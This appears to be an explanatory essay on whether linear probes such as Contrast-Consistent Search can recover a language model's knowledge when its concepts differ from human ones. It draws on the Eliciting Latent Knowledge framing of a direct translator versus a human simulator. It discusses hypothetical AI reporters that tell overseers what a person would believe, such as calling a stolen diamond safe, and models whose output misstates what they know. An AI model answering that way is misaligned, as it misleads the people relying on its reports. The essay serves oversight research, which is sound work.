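# Superhuman knowledge in concepts humans lack, as a limit on probing for truth

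## What does a linear probe on a contrast pair look for?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. Probing for truth means trying to learn the network's answer to a question from the numbers it computes internally rather than from the text it outputs. The two answers can differ, because training pushes the output towards what people write or rate highly, which can be false. Researchers who probe for truth hope that a simple internal signal separates true statements from false ones.

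One objection to this hope is that a system more capable than people might represent the world in concepts that people lack. It might then contain no single signal that corresponds to the answer to a human question. The strength of this objection depends on what the probing methods do and what they assume.

### Activations, directions and probes

A network processes its input in layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers called activations, 4,096 of them in the open model GPT-J. The list can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a direction is a vector in the same space. Projecting the activations onto a direction means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which gives one number. If that number tends to be high for favourable film reviews and low for hostile ones, the direction carries information about sentiment.

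A linear probe is a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a network's activations with a threshold. Researchers train it separately and leave the network itself unchanged. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) reports results for probes on ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs. A probe on an early block got 94% of the pictures wrong, while a probe on the last block got only 31% wrong. Each layer computes only from what the layer before passed on, so no layer can add information about the input. The information used at the last block must therefore have been present in the early one too, but in a form that a weighted sum could not pick out. A failed probe thus does not show that the information is absent, because a probe detects only information that a weighted sum can pick out.

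Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, points out that a probe's high score may reflect only what the input text gives away, and proposes comparing every score with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach. When Garg applied such a floor to four influential studies of language models, one of them about truth, some of the claims held up, but the text itself largely explained others. A high score also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe found.

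### Why labels run out

The usual way to build a truth probe is to collect statements, have people label each one true or false, and fit the probe's weights to the labels. This works for statements like "Cats are mammals". It doesn't work for a superhuman question, which people can ask in their own language and the model can answer, but whose answer no person knows. For example, if a model can predict from a blueprint whether a new kind of bridge will survive a strong earthquake, and no engineer can, then nobody can supply the label.

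The same gap undermines the more direct remedy of training the model to give answers that people judge correct, because training does not penalize errors that the judges cannot detect. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) also raise a conceptual difficulty in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. Human labels record what people think is true, and there is no well-defined procedure for labelling what the model knows.

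One could still fit a probe on questions people can answer and hope it generalizes to the questions they can't. The alternative is to fit the probe without labels.

### Contrast-Consistent Search, step by step

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach. Its method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be right answers to the same question, a property of truth that we can state without knowing any of the answers.

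The method starts by answering every question both yes and no. "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" form a contrast pair, written x+ and x−, and exactly one is true. The researcher records the model's activations on each text, usually at the last word.

Those activations differ in two obvious respects. One text is true and the other false, but also one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and the second difference is of no interest. To remove it, CCS normalises the two groups separately. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. (In practice it also rescales them, which matters less.)

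A made-up example with two entries per activation shows why normalisation is needed. The first entry mostly reflects the final word. Across the dataset, the "Yes" texts average (5, 1) and the "No" texts average (−5, 1). For the question about cats, the "Yes" text gives (5.2, 3.0) and the "No" text gives (−5.1, −0.5). Subtracting each group's average gives (0.2, 2.0) and (−0.1, −1.5). This shrinks the gap in the first entry from 10.3 to 0.3 and leaves the gap in the second at 3.5.

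Next, the probe turns each normalised activation into a number p between 0 and 1, meant to be the probability that the text is true. It takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adds a constant, and passes the result through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number z into that range. With a weight of 0 on the first entry, 1 on the second and a constant of 0, the sums are 2.0 and −1.5, so p(x+) is 0.88 and p(x−) is 0.18.

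Training then adjusts the weights to make a loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs. The loss for one pair has two terms:

- consistency: [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²
- confidence: min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. By itself, it would allow a useless solution in which every text gets 0.5. The confidence term penalizes that solution because it is small only when at least one member of the pair scores low. Several possible probes compare as follows on the cat question.

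| Probe | p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the second entry | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.004 | 0.033 | 0.037 |
| The same, sign reversed | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.004 | 0.014 | 0.018 |
| Weight on the first entry | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| Weight on the first entry, without normalisation | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.5 for every text | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
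| 0.4 for every text | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |

Without normalisation, the best probe by far just detects whether the text ends in "Yes". Normalisation makes that probe do badly. A much larger weight would make it do well again on this one pair, but over many pairs what normalisation leaves in the first entry follows no pattern, so a larger weight only makes the probe's contradictions more confident. But removing the most prominent difference does not guarantee that the next most prominent one is truth, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues point out in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024).

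CCS answers a question by averaging its two readings, p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). In the cat example, the average is (0.88 + 0.82)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

The probe's output could also be read as "No". The reversed probe in the table gives 0.15 and fits the pair equally well. Its loss is slightly lower, but only because the original confidence term rewards low values of p for no good reason. Farquhar and colleagues use a symmetrical version under which the two probes tie. The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues tried both assignments on the test questions and kept the more accurate one, which uses the labels, though only to choose between two options. They also describe a way to choose without labels. If two statements land on opposite sides, one must be false, so the statement that joins them with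 "and" is also false, and the side it lands on is the "false" side. This requires the model to handle "and" correctly.

It is safer not to read the probe's outputs as probabilities. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), who ran CCS on 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, caution that scores for contradictory formulations may not sum to one. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, measured the loss on questions outside the training set and found it was sometimes above 0.2, the loss from giving every statement a score of 0.4. The probe often rated both members of a pair true, or both false. It could still answer correctly, because the answer comes from averaging the "Yes" score with one minus the "No" score, and that average depends only on the difference between the two scores. For example, scores of 0.95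 for "Yes" and 0.70 for "No" contradict each other but yield 0.63, which counts as a "Yes".

### What the 2022 experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, which covered the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, logical entailment, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They mainly compared it with zero-shot prompting, which asks the model the question without worked examples and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. They calibrated this baseline so that each answer came out half the time. They used a linear probe trained with the correct labels as a ceiling. The averages leave out one of the six models, T0, because its training had included nine of the ten datasets.

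| Accuracy, % | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 71.2 |
| Top principal component | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.1 |
| Labelled probe (ceiling) | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 83.7 |

CCS beat prompting by four points on average, but T5 alone accounts for well over half of that gain, and CCS did worse than prompting on RoBERTa. The result drew attention more because a method with almost no access to labels could compete at all than because of the size of the gain.

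A second experiment, closer to the method's purpose, tried to mislead the model by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. UnifiedQA's prompted accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, as one would hope if the activations hold an answer that the output misstates. However, the other models were mostly unaffected by the absurd prefix, and a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the strangeness of the prompt and not from imitation of falsehoods.

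Other checks make the headline result less impressive. Roger found that untrained probes with random weights were already very accurate, and CCS beat them, but not by a huge margin. Part of the reason is that the side of each probe that counts as "true" is chosen using the test set, which guarantees at least 50% accuracy. The original datasets also contained equal numbers of each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that the method can fail without that balance, and nobody can arrange it for questions whose answers are unknown.

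### The pairs matter more than the loss

The original argument for CCS was that few features besides truth would satisfy the consistency requirement. Farquhar and colleagues later proved that arbitrary features can satisfy it too. Results in the original paper had already suggested that the requirement contributed little to CCS's performance. The paper's third method, in the table above, takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most, their top principal component. This method has no explicit consistency term but scores within about a point of CCS.

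Emmons (2023), in *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast consistent search*, drew the conclusion in his title. By his count, this method and a related clustering method reach 97% and 98% of the accuracy of CCS. (The current version of the paper's table puts both slightly higher.) He also explains why the results should be so close. Write X and Y for the projections of the "Yes" and "No" activations onto some direction. After normalisation both average zero, and the variance of their difference is

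Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms measure confidence, since they are large when the projections are far from zero. The last term measures consistency, since it raises the total when X and Y have opposite signs. So once the contrast pairs are built, looking for the direction of greatest variance rewards much the same things as the CCS loss.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested the two terms of the loss separately on a newer model, Llama-2-7b. On statements about which country a city lies in, the full loss gave 99% accuracy, the confidence term alone 98%, and the consistency term alone 70%. They explain the gap by saying that many directions satisfy consistency trivially because the data hardly vary along them, and that the confidence term steers the probe away from those directions.

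A linear probe on a contrast pair finds whatever differs most, and most consistently, between the two completions. If the pairs differ only in truth, the probe finds truth. Schouten and Bloem found a different result on COPA, a dataset where the task is to choose which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third. The leading direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones. Truth seems to have come second, along another direction that predicted the right answer 70% of the time.

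### Three assumptions

Burns and colleagues acknowledge that CCS needs a direction that separates true inputs from false ones, and that it is not clear when a model will have one. Applied to superhuman questions, the hope behind the method comes to three assumptions:

1. The model computes the answer to the question while it processes the text.
2. One direction in its activations carries that answer.
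3. That direction is the same for questions people can answer and for questions they cannot.

A model can have the knowledge to work out an answer without computing it. It might be able to predict how the bridge will behave but not make that prediction when it processes a sentence about the bridge that ends in "Yes". The activations would then not contain the answer, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could find it.

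Even if the model computes the answer, a linear probe can find it only if a weighted sum of the model's activations can recover it. On the 2022 datasets, the labelled probe gets about 84% of the answers right, which is evidence that a usable direction exists for questions of that sort. Nobody can run the same check on superhuman questions, because it requires labels.

Fitting CCS directly to contrast pairs made from superhuman questions would produce a direction, but would not remove the last assumption. One would still have to test the direction on questions with known answers to learn whether it tracks truth, rather than pleasantness or the opinion of some typical author, and the test is informative only if the same direction works for both kinds of question. The 2022 experiments offer some indirect support for a shared direction, since a probe fitted only to Amazon reviews averaged 71.8%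 across the datasets, as good as probes fitted to each one. But people could answer every one of those questions. Even on questions people can answer, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that probes trained on a single task can fail to generalise when the layer, the instructions or the difficulty of the task changes.

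## Why might a more capable model not store the answer as one true-or-false feature?

Collin Burns, the lead author of the paper that introduced CCS, doubted the first of these assumptions. In December 2022 he listed three worries about applying the method to "GPT-n", his name for a future language model that understands the world much better than people do. The first worry was that CCS was still unreliable, which he expected further experiments to fix. He considered the other two more serious, though he suspected both had solutions.

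### Knowledge without a connection to language

Worry 2 is that GPT-n may have superhuman beliefs without working out whether a given sentence is true. Training shapes a network to compute whatever lowers its loss, and computing whether the sentence it is reading is true may not lower the loss often enough for the network to learn to do it. Burns compared this to MuZero, a DeepMind program trained to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. MuZero has superhuman concepts, but they aren't connected to language.

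The program described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) turns its observations so far into an internal state, which is a list of numbers. To look ahead, it computes the next state from a state and a possible move. It is trained to predict from these states only which moves are promising, how the game will turn out, and any points scored on the way. The training doesn't require a state to correspond to a position on the board.

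*Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) found that boards decoded from MuZero's internal states were not always accurate, although the program still played at a superhuman level. In the board game Gomoku, its estimates of who had won stayed accurate for up to ten steps of lookahead past the end of the game. The states seem to have preserved the outcome, which MuZero is trained to predict, better than the position, which it is not trained to reconstruct.

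Someone could use MuZero's estimate of the outcome to answer "Is Black winning?" well, but only if they already knew which number was the estimate. MuZero doesn't take sentences as input, so no one can build a contrast pair for it.

Language models do read sentences, so the comparison is imperfect, but predicting text may not give them any use for whether those sentences are true. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* illustrates this with the concept "tree". People decide whether something is a tree by a procedure that a good enough fake can fool. A model that predicts what people write benefits from learning this procedure, errors included, because the procedure determines what they write. Knowing whether the object really is a tree helps much less. The model might therefore compute "people would call this a tree" without ever computing "this is a tree".

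In Worry 3, the model does compute whether the sentence is true, but it also computes what a human would say, and the probe finds the second feature instead of the first. Burns suggested telling them apart with questions on which people have no opinion. On these, the feature for what a human would say should be close to fifty-fifty, while the model's own answer should be confident. This test needs both features to exist. If Worry 2 is right, the feature we want is missing, and no method of choosing among the others will find it. The two failures can be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the probe does well on easy questions but gives people's answers to hard ones.

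### Two descriptions of the same world

Worry 2 doesn't explain why a model's knowledge would be hard to connect to a sentence. In 2021, Paul Christiano, founder of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, described one possible reason using a small formal model.

He represents a person's understanding of the world by four things:

- S, the set of possible histories of the world, described in human concepts
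- P, a probability for each history
- Ω, the set of possible observations, such as videos
- O, a function from each history to what one would observe if it happened

The AI has its own versions, S′, P′ and O′, but shares Ω, because both receive the same videos. The histories in S′ may look nothing like those in S. For instance, the person might think of a bag as containing four solid objects, while the AI tracks small parts that join and separate continuously.

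A question in ordinary language has a meaning in the person's model. Christiano writes this as a function, Answer, which takes a question q and a probability distribution over S. An ideal human reasoner who sees the video ω gives

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω)).

That is, the person works out which histories fit the video and reads the answer off them. The AI can't apply the same function to its own conclusions, because those are about S′. It first needs a translation, c, which turns each history in S′ into one in S. The answer we want from it is

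IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

In Christiano's example, the AI models bacteria and the person doesn't. The person treats "sick" as a basic concept, without explaining it in terms of anything else. Suppose a video shows Alice looking well at a party, and the AI has noticed what she ate and who coughed on her. It might conclude the following (the numbers are made up).

| The AI's description | Probability | Translation |
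|---|---|---|
| Harmful bacteria are multiplying in her lungs | 0.6 | sick |
| Harmful bacteria are multiplying in her gut | 0.2 | sick |
| A few unusual bacteria live in her lungs and do no damage | 0.1 | healthy |
| She carries no harmful bacteria | 0.1 | healthy |

The rows that translate to "sick" add up to 0.8, so the intended answer to "Is Alice sick?" is "Yes". A person who sees a healthy-looking guest might put the probability at 0.05 and answer "No" without making a mistake by the standards of their own model.

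The translation discards information. It maps the first two rows to the same human state, although the two infections will develop differently. The person will see that difference as the usual unpredictability of sickness. Christiano at first expected this loss to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably tolerable, reasoning that events people can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences people can understand.

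More important for probing, the AI doesn't need the translation to do its job. It can predict the rest of the video from its own model of bacteria and bodies, without using the concept "sick" at all. The concept becomes useful only when the AI has to answer a person's question or predict what a person will do. To predict what the person will do, it needs that person's idea of who is sick, which is HumanAnswer again.

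### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turn this into a training problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. Some plans would let a thief swap the diamond for a convincing fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast would still show a diamond. If the predictor gets the picture right by accounting for the tampering, something in its calculations must reflect the tampering.

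To extract this knowledge, the researchers add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They train it on situations that people fully understand and hope that it also answers honestly in situations people don't fully understand. But at least two different reporters would get a perfect score in this training. The direct translator applies the translation c to what the predictor has worked out. The human simulator uses only the forecast video and the planned actions, and computes what a person who saw them would conclude. The two reporters give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened. If the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there, however, the direct translator answers that it is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

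A truth probe is a very small reporter, and it faces the same ambiguity. The reporter in the 2021 report could be a large neural network, whereas a linear probe can act as a direct translator only if a weighted sum of the activations is enough to translate the answer to the question at hand. A linear probe is also too small to simulate a person, but it may not have to. Training on human text encourages a language model to compute what people would say, and the probe could read off the result. So if the translation is complicated, the probe will probably give the human answer with high confidence, and this failure is harder to notice than finding nothing.

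### How a model's concepts could differ from people's

All this assumes an ontology mismatch, in which the model describes the world using different basic concepts from ours. Christiano and colleagues discuss several kinds of mismatch and find some more worrying than others.

The standard example is a model that uses lower-level concepts than people do. People might think about solid objects and fluids while the AI thinks about atoms, or people might use the standard model of particle physics while the AI uses vibrating strings. The report treats this as a useful mental picture but not as a very likely outcome. It adds that if this did happen, ordinary science would have an unusually good chance of keeping up with the AI, and the right translation between the AI's concepts and ours would probably be relatively easy to pick out.

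A model could also have higher-level concepts that people lack. It might make long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles of sociology that don't mention any individual's beliefs or preferences. Those principles could still yield predictions about individuals, and the model should be good at predicting what individuals say. The report gives no estimate of how likely this is.

The paper's biggest worry by far is messy mismatches, where the model's concepts are neither higher-level nor lower-level than ours and may not be recognizable as abstractions at all. A model might mix rules of thumb about how to reason with beliefs about particular things, or reason directly from a tangle of correlations without any hierarchy. The paper claims only that this is possible, and cites as evidence the language models of the time, whose internal workings researchers could only partly recognize. It also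 says that AI systems may plausibly use mostly familiar concepts, and that nobody knows enough to be confident.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, written by someone else after long discussions with Olah, an interpretability researcher, offers one hypothesis for why greater capability might worsen the mismatch between a model's concepts and ours. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models become clearer again. For example, Olah had found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue up to about human level, after which the concepts would stay crisp but become alien. His prediction about models beyond human level is a guess, since the comparisons behind the earlier trend all involved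 models below that level.

The guess may also be right for some concepts and wrong for others. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that a system that already recognizes dogs well has little reason to change how it does so, because there may be no better way to predict what counts as a dog than the features people use. In fundamental physics, by contrast, people have repeatedly replaced their concepts with more useful ones, and a more capable system would probably continue to do so. If this is right, a model could share our concepts for a question such as "Will the bridge stand?" but answer it by reasoning with concepts we lack.

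The boldest recent version of the idea is in *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that a language model may use distinctions for which no adequate human concept exists. Part of the case is a counting argument. All finite descriptions can be arranged in a single list, but an idealized space of internal states has too many possible properties for any list, so most of those properties have no description. This is true, but it doesn't show whether a trained network uses any of them, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that this is an empirical question. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes machine concepts that people could learn with effort from those that are effectively untranslatable, and conjectures that few of the untranslatable ones matter to what a model does.

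A truth probe could work even if a model's concepts can't be translated into ours, as long as the model reaches a conclusion and stores it where the probe can find it. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes inventing new words for machine concepts. Those words would help people who want to understand a model's reasoning, but someone who only wants to know whether Alice is sick doesn't need a word for bacteria. Similarly, a model could reason about a bridge using concepts humans lack and still store "it will stand" along a single direction. The objection to probing therefore also has to claim that a more capable model might not store its answer this way.

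### Four claims within the objection

People who raise the objection may mean any of four claims. The table applies each to the earlier question of whether a new kind of bridge will survive an earthquake.

| Claim | The bridge case | Probes that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The model never computes the answer | It reads the sentence without predicting how the bridge will behave | All |
| 2. It computes the answer but spreads it out or encodes it differently in different contexts | It concludes that the bridge will fall, but marks this along one direction for steel bridges and another for concrete ones | A single linear probe |
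| 3. Only a complicated translation recovers the answer | It predicts the bridge's behaviour in its own terms, and "survives" is a complicated function of them | Linear probes, and others that are too simple |
| 4. The question has no definite answer in the model's concepts | It predicts an outcome to which "survives" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply | All, but they have nothing to find |

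**The answer is never computed.** This is Worry 2 in its pure form. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* suggests this could happen if the translation requires a complicated circuit that no training example called for. The network would not have learned that circuit, so understanding the question wouldn't help. The post compares the situation to a room containing a person and a computer that simulates the world molecule by molecule. The person may know what we are asking, but still has to work out from the molecules what is going on.

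How plausible this is depends on what the model has to predict. In the vault example, tampering with the camera changes the image the predictor has to forecast, so the predictor must account for it. A language model that has just read "Will the bridge survive? Yes" can usually predict the next few words without working out whether the bridge will survive. Christiano and colleagues suggest, as one informal sign that a model knows a fact, that some feature of its computation reliably tracks the fact and that this lowers the model's loss. By that standard, what a model knows can depend on its task.

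A failed probe can't confirm this claim. It would be stronger evidence if the answer appeared in the activations once the prompt gave the model a use for it. A more powerful probe doesn't settle the question either, even if it succeeds. Given a simulation that describes every molecule in a room, a large enough network could learn to count the people in it, but the network would be computing the count itself because the simulation hadn't.

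**The answer is spread out or depends on context.** This claim concerns linear probes in particular. Spreading alone is a smaller problem, since a weighted sum can collect an answer from thousands of entries. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the person has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country", while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. Translating between them means searching the points for the diamond and checking which of the person's options covers its location. No single variable holds the answer, but the rule for collecting it is simple and always the same. A single direction becomes unreliable when the rule changes with the subject or the setting.

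Even a model that has the same concepts of bridges as engineers could represent the truth of claims about steel and claims about concrete along different directions. This claim is the easiest of the four to test, because researchers can train probes on labelled examples of several kinds of ordinary question and check whether each probe works on the other kinds. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on factual truth can fail to detect sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, though training on all the domains together still yields a general direction.

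**The translation is complicated.** Christiano and colleagues explain why translating between a predictor's concepts and human ones might become a bigger problem with scale. The human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, whose size doesn't depend on how sophisticated the predictor is. The direct translator has to connect human concepts to the predictor's, so it may have to grow as the predictor does. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. A predictor that represents the room as solid objects needs a short translation, and one that represents it as molecules, atoms or fields needs a progressively longer one. At some point the direct translator becomes more complicated than the human simulator, and a training method that favors simple reporters will select the simulator instead. They concede that the example is unrealistic and that the physical world has only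 so many layers, but they expect other kinds of mismatch to have a similar effect.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers preferring fast reporters to simple ones. This could favour the direct translator, which can reuse the predictor's conclusions, whereas the human simulator has to redo a person's reasoning from the start. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, even looking up the relevant conclusions might be slow.

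A short description of what is true can still require an enormous computation, just as a one-line puzzle can have a solution that fills a book. *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* credits Burns with the argument that if a list of correct answers to superhuman questions would single out the direct translator, then the translator has a description no longer than that list, even though nobody can write the list down. The post accepts this but says it doesn't help much, because what matters to someone training a probe is how large the translation is when written as a neural network. Christiano made a similar point in a 2022 exchange with Burns, arguing that the core question is how simply a model represents truth.

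This claim affects linear probes first, but it also affects larger ones. If larger probes succeeded where linear ones failed, that would support the claim, provided the larger probes weren't solving the problem themselves. But a larger probe can fit the easy questions in more ways, including by giving the answer a human would give.

**The question has no definite answer.** In a mild case, the AI has exact information about the few harmless bacteria in Alice's lungs, but it is still unclear whether "sick" applies. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside and ask only for answers that would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. They think this covers more cases than it might seem to. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If the guests caught a virus from one another, the AI may reasonably answer that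 miasma was present, because people use that word for whatever produces this pattern. If someone poisoned the guests, the same answer would be plainly wrong. A probe that finds no answer has not missed anything if the question has none in the model's terms.

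## Why might a capable model store a clean answer anyway?

Despite his worries, Burns hypothesized that GPT-n will probably represent whether its input is true, even on superhuman questions, much as current models represent features that track truth on ordinary ones. If it doesn't do this by default, he expected a suitable prompt or a change in training to make it do so. His argument has two steps, a claim about prompts (Claim 1) and a claim about representations (Claim 2).

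### Correct examples and correct continuations

The first step is to imagine a prompt that nobody can write yet. It lists hard questions whose answers the model has learned but no person knows, gives the correct answer after each, and ends with another question of the same kind. Burns predicted that the model would continue with the correct answer, perhaps after slight changes to the usual training.

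A model that predicts text has to account for who might have written it, and a run of correct answers is strong evidence about that. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the prompt contains 20 correctly answered yes-or-no questions on which a person could only guess. A human author would get all 20 right about once in a million attempts, since 2²⁰ is about 1.05 million. If the model initially gives a 1 in 10,000 probability to an author who knows the answers, the 20 correct answers raise the odds to about 100 to 1 in that author's favour. The best prediction for the next question is then the correct answer.

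The evidence is much weaker if people can guess well. If they would be right 90% of the time, they would get all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The chance that the author really knows would then rise only about eightfold, to roughly 1 in 1,200. So the prompt has to use questions that people have no idea about or get wrong.

A more serious problem is that the model can learn from the examples only if it compares them with what it knows. Under Worry 2, its knowledge may have no connection to the sentences in the prompt, in which case it could not tell 20 correct answers from 20 arbitrary ones. Burns limited the claim to answers the model knows in some reasonable sense, and Christiano accepted it in a reply in the comments. But if "knowing" includes the ability to match a fact to a sentence, the claim assumes part of what is in doubt under Worry 2.

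### Why truth might be worth tracking

Burns then argues that a model which continues such prompts correctly will have learned to represent whether its input is true. Whether the text so far is true depends partly on its author, so representing it helps the model predict what that author will write next. Language models similarly learn a feature for sentiment because it improves their predictions. Someone who has complained about a film for two paragraphs will probably keep complaining.

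In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) turn this into a testable hypothesis. They propose that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to later call the Earth flat.

Their evidence from real text is thin. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened, and 2.1% of these mentions were marked as not having happened. Two mentions from the same article were both marked that way 0.09% of the time, about twice the rate expected by chance. But these labels record how an article presents an event, so an article that correctly reports that a strike did not take place would count towards the "false" total. The figures are therefore weak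 evidence about whether authors' errors cluster.

The experiments with small networks are more informative. Each training example has four parts: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "The capital city of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A network that can tell from the first pair which kind of example it is reading will predict the last attribute better. When there are very many possible attributes, the improvement in its loss approaches

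H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ).

The entropy of the true/false label is one bit when half the examples are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. The networks first memorised the facts and then, over a longer period, learned to separate true from false along a direction.

The paper also explains why the separation is linear. When the network processes an attribute, it combines the attribute in the text with the one stored in its weights, with opposite signs. The two cancel if the statement is true and leave four nonzero entries if it is false. If each of these entries has size 1 and the activation also contains a constant entry of 1, the whole vector has length 1 for a true statement and √5, or about 2.24, for a false one. The network then divides the vector by its length, a step called layer normalisation. The constant entry becomes 1 for the true statement and 0.45 for the false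 one, so a threshold on that entry separates the two. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without normalisation this network's output has no linear separator. The truth direction therefore depends on a detail of the architecture as well as on the usefulness of truth.

This account is harder to extend to superhuman questions. In these experiments, "true" means the attribute that usually follows a subject in the training data, and the network detects it by comparing the text with a memorised fact. The answer to a superhuman question doesn't appear in the training data often enough for the model to memorise it, so the model would have to work out the answer and then store it in a form it could compare with the text.

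The incentive to track truth also weakens when writers can't know the answer to a question. They are right only by luck, so a correct guess on one superhuman question doesn't help the model predict the next. Correct answers then no longer cluster, and that clustering is what makes truth worth tracking. It survives where people learn the answer before they write the text. Burns's example was a GPT-n trained to predict news articles from their publication dates. To predict next year's articles well, it would have to work out what will happen next year, which no person knows now.

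Another result suggests that the signal depends on being useful to the network. When the researchers trained a slightly more flexible version of their simplest network on true examples only, it learned to attend to the current word and ignore the earlier pair. This may help when every example is true, but it left the network unable to handle false ones.

This makes Burns's fallback more important. He suggested prompting GPT-n so that it assigns some real probability to the text having a truthful superhuman author, which would make it useful for the model to compute what such an author believes. He thought that getting a model to compute whether a statement is true would be much easier than getting it to output the result, and a probe needs only the computation. But human text attributed to a superhuman author is mostly fiction, so a model may continue the prompt as fiction. No one could confirm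 from the answers that the prompt had worked, except on questions that later events had settled.

### Representing truth and decoding it

Even if both steps hold, they establish only that the model represents truth in some form. The later layers that use this information are nonlinear, so the model can benefit from a stored answer that no weighted sum can recover. Burns filled this gap by observing that the features neural networks learn often correspond to directions. In a famous example from word vectors, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly "queen". He expected future models to represent truth the way current ones represent sentiment.

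Christiano also accepted the second claim, on a suitable reading of "represent", but it was much less clear to him why a model that understands things people don't would represent sentences about those things in a very simple way. He saw the open question as whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode from the model than "use your knowledge to give the answer that minimizes the loss". If truth is a single direction, it is simpler than almost any way of cheating, such as simulating a person. Christiano thought researchers could then extract it fairly easily, with or without labels.

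He also thought that other features resembling truth would not be a big problem in this case, because a linear probe is far too simple to calculate answers that merely look true. But the probe doesn't need to calculate those answers if the model has already done so.

Christiano's post *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* describes another way the simplest decoding could go wrong. The shortest translation from the model's concepts to ours may go through observations, by generating a video from the model's description and then inferring which situations in human terms could have produced it. This translation would fail on misleading videos, just as the human simulator does.

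Despite these doubts, Christiano thought truth was more likely than not to be the simpler thing to decode, at least for some time after models pass human level. He thought something "kind of crazy" would have to happen for every approach to fail. Burns gave his own hypothesis 75–80% and guessed that Christiano might be at 60%. These numbers are hard to compare directly, because Christiano was judging how simple the truth would be to decode, while most of Burns's probability came from the fallback that a prompt or a change in training would work. Someone could therefore agree with Burns's figure and still think that a probe on an ordinary, unmodified model will probably fail.

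They also interpreted the CCS results differently. Burns was surprised that a method without labels could compete with prompting. Christiano was not, because he expected the activations to contain clean features very similar to whatever the model was about to output. He estimated that CCS closed about half the gap between prompting and the labelled probe, but by the averages given earlier it closed about a quarter, 4.0 points out of 16.5. He added that the labelled probe probably also learns what the task is, so the rest of the gap may not be knowledge that CCS missed. Burns agreed that the results gave little evidence about how future models would store answers to superhuman questions. He also noted that CCS can use a small nonlinear probe, which in preliminary tests did about as well as the linear one but less reliably.

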